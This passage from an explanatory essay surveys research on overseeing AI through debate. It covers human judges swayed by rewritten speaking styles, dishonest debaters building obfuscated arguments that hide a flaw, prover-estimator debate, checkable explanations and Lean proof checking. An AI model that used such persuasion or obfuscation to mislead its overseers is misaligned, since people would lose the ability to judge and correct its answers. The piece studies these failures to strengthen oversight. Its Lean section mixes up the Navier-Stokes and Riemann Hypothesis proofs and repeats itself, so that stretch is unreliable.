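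Half of the participants first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers, a sort of one-round debate. They were not significantly more accurate overall than the other half, but they did better on the questions the AI had got wrong. Their probability estimates were slightly worse on a standard measure. Reading both sides seems to have made people less willing to defer to the AI, which helps only when the AI is wrong.

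Some participants were good at questioning the AI. In 72 conversations, a participant ended with the right answer even though the AI's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of these, the AI had changed its answer during the conversation. In another 40, the participant had caught it contradicting itself or had worked out the answer from its replies. A more capable AI would presumably contradict itself less often, so this skill may soon be of little use.

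### Style and the order of speeches

Debate also fails if the judge rewards the better speaker. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues asked 369 people to judge debates about detective stories. One AI accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's later speeches in styles designed to exploit known weaknesses in human judgement.

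This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side with the rewritten speeches, whether or not that side was right. The average effect across all debaters' speeches might be smaller, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge. But they did not tailor the style to individual judges, which a persuasive AI could learn to do.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this large gap, because there were only four stories, and the honest side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. The two mysteries in which it spoke first may just have been easier.

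People who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on things like motive. Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges towards physical evidence. This might help, but the result doesn't show that it would, because people may have cited physical evidence mostly in stories where it was decisive.

Developers can't hire a person to judge every debate in training, so they would probably use AI judges for most of them, and AI judges are not reliably better. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison by Joshua Engels and colleagues in which debate worked best of four oversight games for a given gap in ability. All four succeeded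 less often as the system under oversight grew stronger.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Even an unbiased judge could fail to find the truth in a long argument. In 2020 Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano had people debate physics problems in front of judges who knew little physics. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, but neither could say where the mistake was. They called these obfuscated arguments.

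For example, suppose an honest debater says that a certain 600-digit number is not prime. Quick tests can establish this without finding any of the number's factors. The liar says that the number is prime, claiming that it has no prime factor below some value X and none between X and the number itself. One of these two claims must be false. But to say which, the honest debater would have to find a factor, and for some numbers of that size nobody knows a practical way to do so.

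The honest debater can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest one can say the same about a long argument that is correct. Checking a sample of the steps doesn't help much. If one step in a thousand is false, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it.

An honest AI can't always avoid this by giving a short argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation may be short in the terms an AI uses but far too long to write out in steps that a person can judge. The AI can then show only a small part of the argument, and the judge has to trust that the opponent would have found any mistake in the rest. This was safe in the debate over prime numbers because the opponent could count the primes and always knew which half was wrong.

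### The prover and the estimator

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed changing the opponent's task. One AI, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only gives the probability that each claim is true, instead of having to find the false one. The prover then has to pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

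In the example of the 600-digit number, the estimator could give each of the liar's two claims a 50% chance of being true. To win, the liar must show that one of these probabilities is wrong, but can't do this reliably because the liar doesn't know where the factors are either. The estimator wins if neither side can locate the flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power. An honest prover can also win, but only under stricter conditions. It must be able to break the problem into claims it can solve, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of those claims don't overturn the conclusion.

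Many correct arguments are not stable. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 independent claims that must all be true. If each has a 99.9% chance of being true, the conclusion has a 90% chance. If the estimator lowers each to 99%, the conclusion drops to 37%. The conclusion's probability would hardly change if it needed only most of the claims to be true. When the prover can't find a stable argument, the method rejects the conclusion even if it is true. Rejecting a true conclusion is safer than accepting a false one if the AI is proposing something dangerous, but the method could also reject much useful work.

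The proof also assumes that humans judge the smallest claims correctly. The detective stories give some reason to doubt this, since style swayed the judges even in a short debate.

An earlier version of the proof defined stability in a way that made the main theorem fail. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who are now co-authors, found and corrected the mistake.

### Explanations that people can check

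Debate is one way to help a person judge an AI's answer. A simpler way is for the AI to explain its answer. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld studied why these explanations so often fail to improve people's decisions, and concluded that they help mainly when they let people verify the answer.

For example, an AI might tell an accountant that a company has overstated its costs. If it explains that the payments in March follow an unusual pattern, the accountant learns what the AI noticed but not whether it is right. If it says that invoices 212 and 348 are for the same delivery, she can open both and check. The second explanation is useful even if she doesn't trust the AI.

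People may feel they have verified an answer when they haven't. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants read long answers from GPT-4, researched them online, and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. A web search, unlike the two invoices, can turn up plenty of material that fits an answer without showing that it is correct.

### Proofs that a computer can check

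In mathematics, people can now leave much of the verification to a machine. Irving and colleagues imagined two AIs debating a proof thousands of pages long in front of a judge who didn't understand most of the words. One AI would claim that the first mistake was in a lemma on page 1,729, and they would argue until they reached a step simple enough for the judge to check.

A proof checker can make such a debate unnecessary. In *On the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had used AI to solve a famous problem about the equations for fluid flow. It wrote its results in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Hours before the announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted progress that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had made on related questions. Lean had checked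 the three results they made public, and they held back another because its check was unfinished.

The proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer can check that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the community certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks. An obfuscated argument would have failed these checks, because it succeeds only when the judge can examine only a small part of it, and Lean checks every step.

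A proof in Lean is demonstrable even to people who can't follow it. A sceptic need only accept the rules of logic and trust that the checking program works. The sceptic doesn't have to care who wrote the proof, how confident they were or how well they argued.

People still have to check that the theorem in the computer is the one they meant. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from a set of definitions, but if somebody has defined a term wrongly, the proof may be a valid proof of something else. The statement and its definitions are far shorter than the proof, so mathematicians can read them.

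Human judges may want to understand a proof as well as confirm that it is correct. Anthropic reports that its AI, Claude, found a new result after being asked to work on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, studied the work to understand what was new and how it related to earlier research. Meanwhile, Claude and another employee translated the result into Lean, a proof-checking program, which confirmed that it was correct.

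Lean could not check most of the claims in the debate experiments. No one can deduce from axioms how well a cloth mask works, because that depends on measurements, and someone has to judge whether the measurements are good. The same is true of most advice about medicine or public policy. An AI may be able to prove that a calculation in such an argument is correct, but the person still has to decide whether the calculation describes the world.
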